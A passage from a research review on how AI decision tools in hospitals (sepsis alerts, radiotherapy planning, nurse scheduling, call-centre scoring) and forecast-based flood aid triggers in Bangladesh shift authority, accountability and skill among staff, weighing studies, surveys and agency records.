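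Some physicians also feared lawsuits. Doctors kept the same right to decide on treatment, but if they decided against it after a warning call and the patient then developed sepsis, the warning could make that decision harder to defend.

The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which led the project, reports that the hospital doubled its compliance with the three-hour part of the Medicare measure after the launch. This figure compares treatment steps before and after the launch, and doesn't measure how many patients survived because of the software. Elish and Watkins wonder whether the nurses' regular reminders, more than the alerts, kept doctors thinking about sepsis. If so, Duke might have got some of the benefit by paying nurses to phone doctors without any AI.

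### One kind of scanner, two hospitals

A much older study suggests that the technology didn't dictate the outcome at Duke. In 1986 the sociologist Stephen Barley compared the radiology departments of two hospitals, code-named Urban and Suburban, as they began using CT scanners. Talking About Organizations' *Institution and Action*, a podcast page about the study, describes episodes of cooperation, conflict and reconciliation between the established radiologists and the young technologists who operated the machines.

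At Suburban, the technologists had used CT before and often knew more about it than the radiologists, who ended up asking their subordinates what an image showed. To avoid this embarrassment, many radiologists began to stay out of the scanning room, which left the technologists to run routine scans as they thought best. At Urban, the technologists were new to CT. Radiologists there gave them detailed orders, reversed their choices and sometimes took over the controls. Technologists gained some independence at both hospitals, but those at Urban gained less, and later.

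*Same technology, different outcome?*, a later reanalysis of Barley's data, questions the usual interpretation, in which the same technology led to very different structures. Barley studied only two departments, so the effect of expertise is hard to separate from the effects of their other differences.

Barley's explanation still helps make sense of Duke. Suburban's technologists gained authority because they understood something that the radiologists needed and couldn't easily learn. The Duke nurses had a score, but they knew no more than the doctors about how the model had produced it, so neither group gained that kind of expertise. Some staff made up their own explanations. One nurse wrongly believed the software searched records for keywords, and one doctor told colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than they were.

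### When expert judgement rusts

Unlike the nurses at Duke, who had to persuade someone else to act, cancer specialists who plan radiation treatment make the decision themselves. But working with AI for a year may have made it harder for them to disagree with it.

In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed 42 people at a North American hospital system during its first year of routinely using a program they call RadPlan. RadPlan drafts radiation plans, which have to destroy the tumour while sparing the organs around it, and mistakes can't be undone. Radiation oncologists, medical physicists and dosimetrists (specialists in designing the dose) then review and adjust the drafts. The participants also included eight hospital administrators.

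The researchers watched 52 sessions in which staff described their thinking as they worked. They also held 24 interviews between the second and eleventh months, and five workshops in which participants drew comic strips about their relationship with the software.

By the hospital's own measures, RadPlan made planning 15% faster and the plans slightly better. But one senior radiation oncologist told the researchers, "My intuition is rusting." This doctor used to sense immediately when something was wrong with a complex plan, and now had that feeling less often. Ehsan and colleagues call this gradual dulling of expert judgement *intuition rust*. They describe its early effects as asymptomatic, because speed and plan quality still look good while the specialists' habits are changing.

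One dosimetrist who used to draft three or four plans by hand often stopped at one or two after seeing RadPlan's version. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less skilled at planning by hand. In one workshop, the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without the software. They managed it, but they took longer than they used to and felt uncomfortable.

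This is suggestive evidence, but the exercise didn't measure how much skill anyone lost. It was informal and involved very few people, who may have been out of practice with an old routine. Drafting a plan more slowly also doesn't show that someone has become worse at spotting a dangerous one. The researchers also changed the conditions during the year. After staff raised concerns, the researchers added a display showing which colleagues had contributed to a plan, what they had done and why. Ehsan and colleagues do cite other research in which endoscopists, who examine the inside of the body with a camera, became worse at working without AI.

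If the effect is real, it weakens specialists' power to override the AI without any change in the rules. A specialist has to notice that a plan is wrong before rejecting it, and the doctor quoted above noticed less. The specialist must then trust their own judgement, but one physicist reported sometimes doubting theirs even when they disagreed with the AI. Someone also has to produce a better plan in time, and one dosimetrist said it would be a struggle to keep up with the caseload without RadPlan. The hospital had used the time saved to treat more patients, so rejecting a plan now delayed more people.

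Intuition rust, the dulling of specialists' judgment as they rely on AI, would gradually lower the share of the AI's errors that they correct. A hospital that measured this share only when the system was new would therefore overestimate how many of the AI's errors its staff still correct.

Experienced specialists tended to trust RadPlan on routine cases and question it on unusual ones, and one radiation oncologist ignored its plans for patients with difficult anatomy. Less experienced staff sometimes trusted it too much, even on complex cases. They also had fewer chances to develop their own skills, though they may have had less skill to lose.

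A few people deliberately kept up their skills. One planned at least one case a week without the software. A physicist ran a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted RadPlan's output, with a free coffee for the closest guess. These were personal habits. When one physicist argued in a workshop for regular practice time, an administrator answered, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." Clinicians may want to stay able to overrule a machine, but managers control the time they would need to practise, though unions could bargain for it.

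### Assistant, arbiter or manager

The position of an AI system in the chain of decisions affects what workers need from it. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 US workers at their workplaces, six in healthcare, five in finance and five in a group they call management, which ranged from a recruiting director to crew members at a multinational chain. They found AI in three roles:

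- As an *assistant*, the AI supports a worker who makes the decision and answers for it. A radiologist described such a system as being in the background, with humans making the final call.
- As an *arbiter*, it makes the decision, and a worker has to explain it to the person affected. Bank staff were in this position when software approved or refused loans.
- As a *manager*, it directs the work, or its recommendation becomes the course that everyone is expected to follow. The recruiting director said that people who disagreed with a recommendation had to explain themselves to the team.

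Lee and colleagues use these cases to define *accountability-authority asymmetry*, an arrangement in which workers answer for outcomes that the system decided. This asymmetry was clearest in the banks. "Even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it", one banker said of refused loans. Two others described customers who had gone bankrupt after a medical insurance problem or a natural disaster. They thought these circumstances should count, but the software gave them few ways to record the exception or change the result.

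This is weaker evidence about hospitals than the term might suggest. All six healthcare workers were doctors, two of them radiologists, and in every case the AI only assisted them. Lee and colleagues therefore saw the asymmetry mainly in finance and, in a different form, in management. Each role also came from a single sector, so the interviews can't show whether the bankers felt powerless because the software decided or because they rank lower in a bank than doctors do in a hospital.

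Nurses might have described the same hospital software differently from doctors. At Duke, Sepsis Watch was an assistant to an emergency physician but closer to a manager for the rapid response nurse, since it determined whom the nurse had to call. The nurse also had to justify a score that nobody could explain, much like the bankers, although a doctor made the final decision. In Henderson, a doctor could set aside the alert, but Adam Hart received it as an instruction. A hospital that asks only its doctors could therefore conclude in good faith that its AI only assists staff.

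Each role also needs a different kind of explanation. Someone using an AI assistant needs to know when it is likely to be wrong. A banker needs reasons to give a customer, and ideally a change that would get the loan approved. Workers under an AI manager wanted to see patterns over time. One crew member suspected that the system always gave the same colleague the same station, perhaps because that person was faster, but had no way to check. Explaining one day's assignment would not have settled this. For nurses, the equivalent would be a record of whose patients the alerts keep taking them away from.

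The crew member also missed talking to managers and colleagues, since the software now handled much of what they used to discuss. At Duke, an AI system led to conversations between nurses and doctors who had never dealt with each other. The results differed because of how the employers organised the work. Duke required a phone call where it could have used a cheaper pop-up.

### Two professions and one fetal monitor

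Cardiotocography (CTG) records a baby's heartbeat and the mother's contractions during labour. Midwives and obstetricians both use it to judge whether to intervene, for example with a caesarean section, but they can disagree about how to interpret the recording. Researchers in Oxford are developing OxSys, an AI system that combines the recording with other risk factors.

Dlugatch, Georgieva and Kerasidou (2024), in *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance*, interviewed eight obstetricians and five midwives in England about such a system. None had used it, so their answers describe what they expected. Both professions wanted accurate warnings and evidence that the system improved births, and neither cared much whether a university or a company had built it. Participants from both also wanted to judge the research for themselves. Many wanted clinicians to keep the final responsibility.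 One obstetrician pointed out that nobody could defend a decision in court by saying the computer had approved it.

Obstetricians and midwives sometimes emphasized different things. One obstetrician described the specialty as exceptionally averse to risk and said, "I don't want low risk, I want none." A midwife stressed knowing the woman and "noticing something slightly different about a person", which she thought technology couldn't improve.

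These remarks suggest that a single score might mean different things to each profession. A midwife uneasy about a woman with a low score would be in the same position as a nurse worried about a patient with a green CONCERN icon. If the score is high and the midwife thinks labour is going normally, an obstetrician who fears litigation may intervene anyway. In both cases, the score would strengthen the position of whoever's judgement it matched. An accurate score could also help a midwife whose concerns doctors had been slow to take seriously.

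The interviews don't establish that midwives and obstetricians divide along these lines. Another midwife defended interventions, saying they get a bad name but some babies will die unless they are born quickly. Dlugatch and colleagues say they only touched on differences between the professions, and recommend more research on those differences.

### Who takes on the extra work

Hospitals have some choice over who does the repair work. In *Local Adaptation Without Work Intensification* (2022), Katherine Kellogg, who studies work and organisations at MIT, writes that when departments adapt new digital technology for themselves, people with more power can easily pass the added tasks down to those with less. Her alternative is experimentalist governance, in which central managers set the goals, departments try out ways to meet them, and both revise the arrangement as results come in.

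During Duke's pilot, a committee of emergency doctors, nursing leaders, hospital physicians and technical staff met every month and changed the procedure in response to complaints from front-line staff. After Sandhu's interviews, nurses no longer had to call about patients whose doctors had already ruled out sepsis or begun treatment, which spared both groups pointless conversations. The hospital also paid for at least part of the integration work by creating a full-time post for someone to work with clinicians on the new system. Nurses were still responsible for making the calls.

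Bailey (2020) studied an algorithm for detecting acute kidney injury in two English hospitals and found that coordinating work related to the algorithm could hide the work of caring for patients. The result was an organisation oriented more towards the algorithm than towards people.

### How far these cases generalise

In these studies, control shifted with changes in who had to make the call, who had to explain the result and who still had time to check it. None of the studies describes a hospital that formally transferred a clinical decision from one profession to another. In most cases, people lower in the hierarchy took on new tasks while their superiors kept the final say.

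Rank alone doesn't predict who loses authority when a hospital introduces AI. Suburban's technologists gained independence because they were hard to replace. Duke's emergency physicians lost some freedom to set their own priorities, even though they outranked the nurses who telephoned them. The specialists who ignored RadPlan in difficult cases kept control without formal protection, relying only on their experience.

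The choice of sites probably makes the findings too favourable. A hospital that lets an anthropologist interview its staff is probably more willing than most to hear complaints. Duke's own clinicians led the project, and its developers asked Elish to study it because they expected problems. Four of the 15 people Sandhu interviewed had helped to develop the system, and several of the people who wrote that study are also named as inventors of the model.

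Elish attributes much of Duke's success to the team building the tool for one emergency department, with constant advice from its staff. In July 2019 the university licensed the model to a company, Cohere Med. A hospital that bought the model would get the software but would have to find its own nurses willing to telephone the doctors, and give those nurses time to learn how.

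## Surveys and testimony: what health workers report

Researchers could study Duke and the radiotherapy staff because their hospitals cooperated. Surveys and interviews arranged through a union can reach nurses whose employers might have refused. But unions choose which nurses to put forward, just as employers and software companies choose which results to publish. Workers' reports are also better evidence of how much control workers feel they have than of who made a particular decision. A nurse who feels powerless may overrule the software more often than one who feels in charge.

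### A night shift made of many nurses' stories

In November 2026 the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation critical of the AI industry, published *AI Comes for Nursing* by Wells and Park (2026). Wells and Park held eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses from six states and a workshop with about 60 nurses, according to *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026) from the Chinese news service 格隆汇 (Gelonghui). All the participants belonged to National Nurses United (NNU), a US nurses' union. The researchers used the focus groups, industry sources and news reports to list the AI tools a nurse encounters in a typical day, then examined three in depth. They left out older scoring tools with fixed rules, so they would probably not have counted a simple sepsis alert like Loma Linda's as AI.

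Their report opens with Susan, a fictional nurse whose night shift is a composite of real nurses' experiences. She had asked not to work that night, but all week she couldn't find anyone able to override the scheduling system. By morning she has dealt with at least eight kinds of AI. The composite conveys what nurses object to, but it puts into one night problems that may rarely occur together.

Wells and Park acknowledge that their sample is too small to show how common these experiences are or to compare types of hospital. The AI Now Institute is also not a neutral observer, since it calls its health research "action-oriented" in *Expanding our AI and healthcare portfolio*. Some press coverage was much less careful. El Financiero's headline, *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), translates as "AI 'enslaves' nurses in the United States".

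### Who can change the schedule

HCA Healthcare, the largest US hospital chain, developed the scheduling tool in the study, Timpani, with the software company Palantir and uses it at about 130 sites. Timpani affects how many nurses are on a ward and how experienced they are, though it doesn't choose anyone's treatment. Nurses in the study said it had assigned six shifts in a row, ignored requests for leave and once left an intensive care unit badly short of staff.

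Nurses at HCA said that some local managers could edit the scheduling AI's schedules at first, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), which summarizes a WIRED investigation. Now someone has to flag a problem shift to a central team at HCA's headquarters in Nashville, which reviews appeals without direct communication. Nurses who lose an appeal can still try to swap shifts, which two of them said works about half the time.

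HCA says that nursing leaders, not its scheduling software Timpani, make the final decisions. In HCA Healthcare's *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025), a director at a Tennessee hospital says she assured her staff that she would review the schedules herself. But a manager who can review a schedule may not be able to change it. If the nurses are right, Timpani moved authority from local managers to headquarters, where people can still overrule the software.

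HCA and its nurses also disagree about days off. HCA says Timpani schedules nurses for an average of 1% of the days they have asked not to work. Lee Barker, an HCA nurse in Missouri, said that in less than a year essentially every nurse at one facility had been scheduled on a day they had asked to have off. Both accounts may be true, because a low refusal rate can still affect most nurses over a year. If a nurse asks for two particular days off each week, or 104 a year, and each request has an independent 1% chance of refusal, the chance of at least one refusal in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁴, or about 65%. With the 2% refusal rate that HCA reported in 2025, it is about 88%.

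An HCA executive wrote that over 98% of Timpani's schedules "include a mix of skill and experiences". Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse in Florida with ten years at the bedside, described recent shifts on which she was the only experienced nurse among five. She said her sickest patients had to wait while she helped the others with easier cases. Shifts like hers also include a mix of experience, so HCA's figure doesn't contradict her account.

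Retzloff and Barker are both NNU leaders, and the union represents only about 10,000 of HCA's 100,000 nurses. HCA objected that the opinions of 16 union members can't measure how well the software works, and said the software had saved nursing managers a lot of time. Outsiders can't easily check either side's claims. NNU says HCA rejected its requests for information about the technology. A former HCA data science manager alleges in a lawsuit that the company routinely deleted data Timpani used, making its performance impossible to audit. HCA had not formally responded in court by early October 2026. The dispute has since grown, and WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026) reported plans for a demonstration in Tampa on 2 December against the Palantir contracts.

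### Monitoring and charting

Wells and Park examined Oxevision, which uses a camera to monitor patients in their rooms. In the composite story, a remote nurse interrupts Susan while she is checking on one patient and sends her to another who is at risk of falling. Susan never learns the remote nurse's name or location, so she can't easily argue. A bedside nurse in this position can usually decide what the second patient needs, but may have little say in whether to leave the first. At Elven Mitchell's hospital in Modesto, policy required staff to evaluate every alert.

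The study's charting software comes from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. Susan looks for errors in AI-written summaries and AI-generated orders and suggests corrections. Nurses have more control over charting than over schedules because they can check a summary against the patient. But a nurse who rejects an order still needs a prescriber to write a new one, as Adam Hart did in Henderson.

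Omissions are harder to catch than errors. ASRN's *Nurses Don't Trust Employers To Safely Implement AI Tools* quotes a nurse named Breslin, whose hospital had replaced conversations between emergency nurses and the nurses taking over their patients with automated reports. One report left out that a patient had COVID-19, and Breslin walked into the room without a mask. He still had the right to question the report, but he no longer had the conversation in which he would have done so.

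### The union's survey of 2024

NNU had already asked nurses about their power to change what such systems produce. More than 2,000 nurses responded to its 2024 survey. National Nurses United's *Risky Business* and the Advisory Board (2024), a healthcare research company, report these figures:

- About half said their workplace used algorithms to determine patient acuity, meaning how ill patients are and how much nursing they need.
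- About two-thirds said the computer's measurement of acuity did not match their own assessment.
- 29% said they could not override the system when they disagreed with it.
- Where software predicted patients' outcomes, complications or discharge needs, 40% said they could not modify the scores to reflect their clinical judgement.
- 60% did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI.

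The answers about overriding are the most useful, because a nurse can check whether the software allows a score to be changed. They also imply that most nurses did not report being unable to change scores. The figure for mismatches is harder to interpret, because it could include nurses who had disagreed with the computer only once, and a disagreement doesn't show who was right. A useful score will also sometimes differ from the nurse's opinion, since one that always matched it would add no information.

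Acuity scores affect authority because hospitals use them to decide how many nurses a ward needs. In *I’m a neurology ICU nurse*, by Kennedy and Cockerell, an intensive care nurse says that staff used to cite a patient's score when they argued for more help. The new software gave numbers "on a scale of one to infinity" that nobody understood, so nurses could no longer use them to show that a patient needed a nurse's full attention. The nurse suspected that this was the purpose. The account can't establish that, but nurses would lose this way of arguing for more help in either case.

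NNU was not neutral about AI when it ran the survey. Cathy Kennedy, one of its presidents, told Tech Policy Press in *The nurses union breaking ranks to fight AI in hospitals* that the union's suspicion of AI went back to the early 2000s and grew out of its opposition to earlier algorithms. Nurses who shared this suspicion may have been more likely to respond. The survey is also more than two years old, and hospitals have since added many new tools.

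Newer surveys ask about different uses of AI. *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) reports that 65% of hospital nursing professionals in one survey described behavioural tracking at work. *What nurses need from AI now*, from the medical publisher Elsevier, reports that 34% of nurses who used specialised clinical AI tools used them to support care decisions. Elsevier sells information products to hospitals, while NNU bargains with them, and each asked about the uses of AI it deals with. The same nurse could easily report both, consulting one program about a drug while another records how fast the nurse works.

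### Advice nurses at Kaiser Permanente

Nurses who answer Kaiser Permanente's advice and triage lines decide how urgently callers need care. In The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care — worse* (2026), seven current and former nurses said that managers criticised nurses who spent more than 15 minutes on a call, that call time counted towards a monthly performance score, and that software tried to predict each day whether nurses were being unproductive.

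Two nurses had the formal authority to continue a difficult call, but only one felt able to use it. The first had a caller who had just learned that her cancer was terminal. The nurse wanted to comfort her but held back, fearing a lower score and a reprimand. The second, Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, stayed on the line for over an hour with a suicidal man until the police arrived, knowing that the call would raise her average call time for weeks.

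Pa Vue, a nurse who has attended performance meetings as a union representative, said she had seen nurses receive lower scores for overriding software recommendations based on their professional opinion, or for booking an appointment without consulting a doctor. She also recalled losing points herself for repeating advice to a caller who she feared had a heart problem.

Kaiser denied part of this account. It said it "does not use Average Handle Time to assess agent performance", and that people review the results of any tools it uses in its contact centres. However, an undated issue of National Nurses United's magazine describes a written record of a verbal warning in which a Kaiser manager criticised a nurse's average call times as too long. If the record is genuine, either Kaiser has since changed its practice or the manager was not following its policy.

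Kaiser nurses said their employer tested an AI tool from summer to November 2024 that rated their empathy and tone of voice. The nurses had petitioned for more transparency and the right to use their professional judgement. One nurse said the tool "would grade us wrong all the time". Kaiser declined to answer questions about it.

It is unclear whether the pressure harmed any patients. Nurses don't learn what happens after a call ends, and a 2024 public records request found no patient complaints to the state regulator about Kaiser's call times. Sanchez had not seen anyone fired for long calls. The interviews appeared the month the nurses' union began bargaining with Kaiser over a new contract, with AI a likely issue. Several of the nurses quoted were union representatives. Both sides had a reason to influence public opinion, though this doesn't make the nurses' accounts false.

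Kaiser has a stronger case for the system its hospitals use to warn when patients are getting worse. The company credits it with saving about 500 lives a year. In 2024, a Kaiser nurse told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that the system also raised false alarms and missed some deteriorating patients. Both accounts can be true, since a nurse who answers a false alarm can't see the deaths the system prevented elsewhere.

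According to CalMatters' *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (2026), a health workers' union alleges that Kaiser screens mental health patients with an online tool and that no clinician reviews their answers in real time. If so, clinicians have no recommendation to override at that stage.

### Nurses who find AI helpful

Testimony collected outside unions is sometimes more favourable. Alanazi, Tawfik and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Experiences With Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 210 intensive care nurses at six Egyptian hospitals and interviewed 14. The nurses said AI tools could help with alerts, reviewing information, managing their work and communicating with colleagues, but they also worried about trust, empathy, training and relying on the tools too much. The interviewers asked for specific examples and avoided questions that assumed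 AI had had an effect, which makes the favourable answers more credible.

The survey did not establish that AI improved care. Alanazi and colleagues measured how often nurses missed or delayed necessary tasks, and found no significant difference between those who had received AI training or support and those who had not. They couldn't compare nurses who used AI with nurses who didn't, because the study included only nurses who had used it. The nurses decided for themselves what counted as exposure to AI, and the researchers did not record which products they meant. The nurses' average age was about 26, so their answers may not represent the views of nurses with decades of experience.

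American nurses outside the union's samples also express mixed views. Rossetti (2026), who led the CONCERN trial and is a named inventor on a patent application for the system, quoted a nurse from a national sample who welcomed AI but thought it "shouldn't be the end all be all". Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, a professional organisation, wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI. Hagland (2026) interviewed him about sepsis alerts and the extra work a new tool can bring.

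### Which tasks staff would hand over

Questions about "AI" in general can hide that people would delegate some tasks and not others. Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024), in *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, divided intensive care work into six tasks and asked 19 data scientists how far AI should take over each one. The data scientists answered anonymously over three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing the group's answers and reasons. The researchers also interviewed 25 physicians and 36 nurses. The data scientists and clinicians broadly agreed on the roles in the table.

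| Task | Preferred role for AI | Data scientists who thought AI should be used |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring patient data | Works without human input; people step in when it fails | 92% |
| Documenting clinical information | Does the work, with people making it more reliable | 100% |
| Analysing medical data | Does the work, with people making it more reliable | 92% |
| Prescribing medication or treatment | Assists a person, who is always needed | 92% |
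| Diagnosing | Assists a person, who is always needed | 53% |
| Interacting with patients | None | 0% |

The agreement on monitoring is weaker than it looks. About 73% of the data scientists chose full automation, just above the 70% that the researchers had set as consensus. But in the paper, one expert makes up 9.1% of the group and two make up 18.2%, which fits a panel of 11, not 19. So only eight people may have supported full automation. One of them saw little risk in it, saying that if the system sometimes failed, "it's not that patients will die from this".

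Clinicians' support for automated monitoring doesn't necessarily contradict the complaints from Modesto, because the intensive care staff were imagining a reliable system, while Elven Mitchell was answering alerts that were wrong about half the time. Software can monitor a heart rate without help, but someone still has to go to the bedside when it raises an alarm.

Bienefeld and colleagues also connect control with accountability. Their advice on an AI that clinicians can't interpret, predict or control depends on its reliability. If it is less reliable than the clinicians, the researchers recommend not using it for the task or making someone else accountable. If it is at least as reliable as people, they suggest considering full automation. Both recommendations would spare nurses and doctors from answering for a system they can't control, although full automation would do so by removing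 them from the decision.

### What doctors and nurses say about control

Doctors and nurses are rarely asked the same question. The AMA's 2026 survey of physicians has no figures on overriding to compare with NNU's, and Lee and colleagues interviewed doctors but no nurses. In *Ethical implications of AI-driven clinical decision support systems on healthcare resource allocation*, Elgin and Elgin (2024) interviewed 23 physicians, nurses, administrators and ethicists in Turkey, who expressed concern about changing professional roles. But the interviewers had chosen this theme in advance, so the answers don't show whether the interviewees would have raised it themselves.

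*AI Interventions to Alleviate Healthcare Shortages and Enhance Work Conditions* (Bienefeld, Keller and Grote, 2025) offers a more direct comparison. Bienefeld observed 30 morning shifts in six intensive care units and interviewed 12 senior doctors and nurses who ran the units or trained their staff. Physicians already had a lot of freedom to decide, while nurses often had to wait for a physician's approval before giving a drug, even when they could see what the patient needed.

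The researchers therefore think physicians could lose some independence if AI took over the analysis of medical data, while nurses could gain some if it helped them analyse data or deliver certain treatments themselves. One head of nurse education wanted this change, and suggested that instead of waiting for a doctor, nurses could check with an AI "right there in the moment and have the competence to act".

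This is a forecast based on how the units worked without AI, and it is nearly the opposite of what the nurses at HCA and Kaiser report. The purpose of the software probably explains much of the difference. Timpani and Kaiser's performance scores help managers direct nurses, while the head of education was imagining a tool that would let nurses do more for their patients. A scheduling program can reduce a nurse's control without any change to professional rules, but letting nurses treat patients on an AI's advice would require new training and responsibilities, as Bienefeld and colleagues point out. In a state like Nevada, it would also require a change in the law.

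## Disaster response: what operating records show

Some disaster agencies agree in advance how bad a forecast must be for them to send aid. When a forecast is that bad, they send aid without meeting again. These agencies have made the decision earlier, whereas HCA's nurses say that the power to change a schedule moved from their own managers to a distant headquarters.

There is much less evidence on how this works in disaster response than in hospitals, where researchers have run randomised trials on tens of thousands of patients and interviewed the staff involved. For disasters, the most useful records are agencies' reports on their own schemes and the results of simulated emergencies. The agencies' reports are detailed on dates, sums of money and who approved what, but much less so on disagreements, such as when a field officer thought the forecast was wrong. Agencies that depend on donors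 also have a reason to publicise their successes. For emergency calls, the Copenhagen dispatch trial is still the clearest evidence of what staff do with an AI's alert.

### A flood plan for the Jamuna

*Anticipatory action* is aid that agencies send before a predicted disaster. Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action. Pilot 2020 Monsoon floods in Bangladesh* lists three parts that agencies agree on beforehand: the forecast and its trigger, the actions that follow, and the money to pay for them.

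The 2020 pilot covered five districts along the Jamuna, one of Bangladesh's largest rivers, and its trigger had two stages. The first, readiness, required a ten-day forecast showing a more than 50% chance that the river would exceed 100,000 cubic metres per second at the Bahadurabad gauging station over a three-day period. A flow that large occurs about one year in five. The forecast could come from the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), a European system that simulates rivers using weather forecasts, or from Bangladesh's own Flood Forecasting and Warning Centre. The second stage, activation, used the Bangladeshi centre's forecast, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data, a UN data team.

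GloFAS relies mainly on physical simulation, not machine learning, but as with hospital alerts, this makes little difference to who has authority.

The table lists the decisions in the order people made them. Its dates and names come mainly from PreventionWeb's *Flood 2020, trigger analysis* and the Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh*.

| Decision | Who or what settled it | When |
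|---|---|---|
| How severe and how likely a flood must be | The UN and its partners, with a UN data team testing the thresholds | Before the end of June 2020 |
| Which agencies get money, how much and for what | The UN's Resident Coordinator in Bangladesh and its global Emergency Relief Coordinator | Late June |
| Whether to release the money | The readiness trigger | 4 July |
| Whether to start giving aid | The activation trigger, based on the government's forecast | 11 July |
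| How to get aid to people | Staff of the agencies and their partners | The days that followed |

The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund released $5.2 million to three UN agencies, which spent most of it on cash for households, according to Anticipation Hub's *How Can Anticipatory Action Reach Scale and Sustainability*. The agencies and their partners helped about 220,000 people within five days. The response eventually reached 321,715 people directly, short of the 390,000 planned, as Anticipation Hub's *Bangladesh Rapid Response* reports.

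The two coordinators had the formal authority, and they had used it before the flood was forecast. In early July, the release of the money depended on a river forecast. Field staff still had to find the families and deliver the aid, but they no longer had to persuade anyone that the situation was serious enough to pay for it. An officer who thought it was not also no longer had the usual chance to object.

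A later evaluation found that people who received early aid were more likely to evacuate their families and livestock, and lost fewer possessions, according to Alhassan on PreventionWeb, a disaster-prevention site. This is good evidence that early aid helps, but it doesn't show that a trigger decides better than a person would. Showing that would require comparing the trigger with a manager who had the same forecast and the same money ready to spend. The World Bank's *Forecast Based Anticipatory Action Impact Evaluation 2024* (2025) documents a newer household survey that covers subjects such as food security, psychological wellbeing and migration. These are also effects on the people who needed aid, so measuring them can't show who should decide when to send it.

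### Who chose the threshold

Technical staff who would not normally decide on emergency aid helped shape the trigger in Bangladesh, and so gained some of the real authority. The Centre for Humanitarian Data compared past forecasts with records of flooding since 1987 to see how often the models had been right and how often they had raised false alarms. Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory Action Pilot 2020 Trigger Analysis Bangladesh* lists the questions that disaster managers need to answer, including what level of flooding is dangerous, how much warning the forecast gives and how probable the flood must be.

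Data can answer only some of this. Past records can show how often a 50% forecast came true, but they can't show whether 50% is the right point at which to act. Suppose that early aid costs C and that it prevents damage worth L if the flood comes. If the probability of a flood is p, acting is worthwhile on average when

p × L > C, or p > C/L

A threshold of 50% is therefore right if early aid prevents damage worth twice what it costs. If it prevents damage worth five times its cost, the threshold should be 20%. The threshold for the readiness stage should be lower still if that stage commits the agencies only to cheap preparation.

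There are also reasons to set the threshold higher. People may stop listening after several false alarms, and money spent on a false alarm may not be available for the next flood. But cash is still useful to a poor family if the river stays low, so a false alarm wastes less than the formula implies. Weighing these points is a judgement about values, even though the resulting threshold looks like a technical setting.

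When the trigger misses a flood, the families along the river bear most of the loss, while the fund and the agencies pay for false alarms. The officials who approved the trigger in 2020 worked for those organisations, which could have made them more reluctant to risk a false alarm than the families would want. A manager deciding on the day would work for the same organisations, but would at least be in contact with people whose homes were about to flood.

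Whoever can delay a change has some of the authority. The Bangladesh Red Crescent has its own flood plan for the Jamuna and wants to extend it to the Padma, another major river. The national weather and river agencies, which work by consensus, need to review the new thresholds, and this has taken longer than planned. The Red Crescent therefore asked to keep the old plan in force until 31 October 2026, according to the IFRC, the international federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent societies. As a result, the old plan determined who would get early help for another flood season.

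### Sixteen minutes in July 2024

The trigger for the Jamuna was next reached on 4 July 2024. CERF allocated $6.2 million within 16 minutes of the flood alert, according to Alhassan. That is too little time to weigh a decision of that size, but officials had already made it. Humanitarian Action's *Pooled Funds* (2024) reports that 69% of the money went to cash aid.

The agencies had also decided in advance who would receive the money. According to Financial Protection Forum's *Anticipatory Action in Bangladesh* (2025), the UN World Food Programme (WFP) had registered 500,000 households and could pay them through bKash, a mobile money service. Registration saves days of work when a flood is coming. It also means a family's chance of help depends partly on a list somebody drew up months earlier, which may not include a family that has since moved to the riverbank.

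WFP says the action started four days before the flood and covered more people than any earlier action of its kind for a fast-moving hazard. The sources differ on how many people it covered. Alhassan gives about 430,000, WFP's slides 478,140, CERF's account more than 500,000, and United Nations in Bangladesh around 600,000. United Nations in Bangladesh also gives total funding of about $8.9 million, while Alhassan's figures add up to $8.5 million. The sources may be counting different partners or periods, so all the figures could be right. But the highest count of people is about 40% above the lowest, and an outsider who wanted to hold the agencies to account would first have to work out which one to use.

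The Red Crescent acted on the same river, the Jamuna, under its own plan, which triggered on 9 July, five days after CERF's. The gap seems to come from how each organisation wrote its plan. The IFRC's *Early Action Protocol Activation Report* (2025) records that the Red Crescent assisted 28,948 people with a budget of 259,432 Swiss francs, and that its plan dated from July 2021. The staff who carried it out were following a decision that was almost three years old, and some of the people who made it may have left their posts.

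Deciding early helps regardless of the quality of the forecast, because a plan that needs no meeting still works when officials can't meet. Bangladesh was going through nationwide protests and a curfew at the time, which could easily have delayed an ordinary decision. The UN described the timing as particularly critical for this reason. Staff still have to be able to reach people, and mobile payments probably helped in this case.

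### False alarms, misses and late triggers

Floods followed both of the large activations, so they don't show how agencies or villagers react after a false alarm. The two-stage design limits the damage a false alarm can do. In 2020 the stages were a week apart. If the government's forecast had fallen during that week, the agencies would have prepared for nothing but would not yet have handed out the cash, which they could hardly have asked households to return.

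CERF raised the sum available to $7.5 million for 2021 and 2022, but the river forecasts did not reach the threshold in either year, so it released none of the money. OCHA, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid, lists only 2020 and 2024 as years in which its flood plan was active. That is about what one would expect from a threshold set at a one-in-five-year flood, and it doesn't mean the system failed. However, a field manager who saw families flooded by a smaller rise in the river could not have used this money for them. The pilot was also limited to five districts on one river, so a flood elsewhere in the country could not have triggered a payment, however severe.

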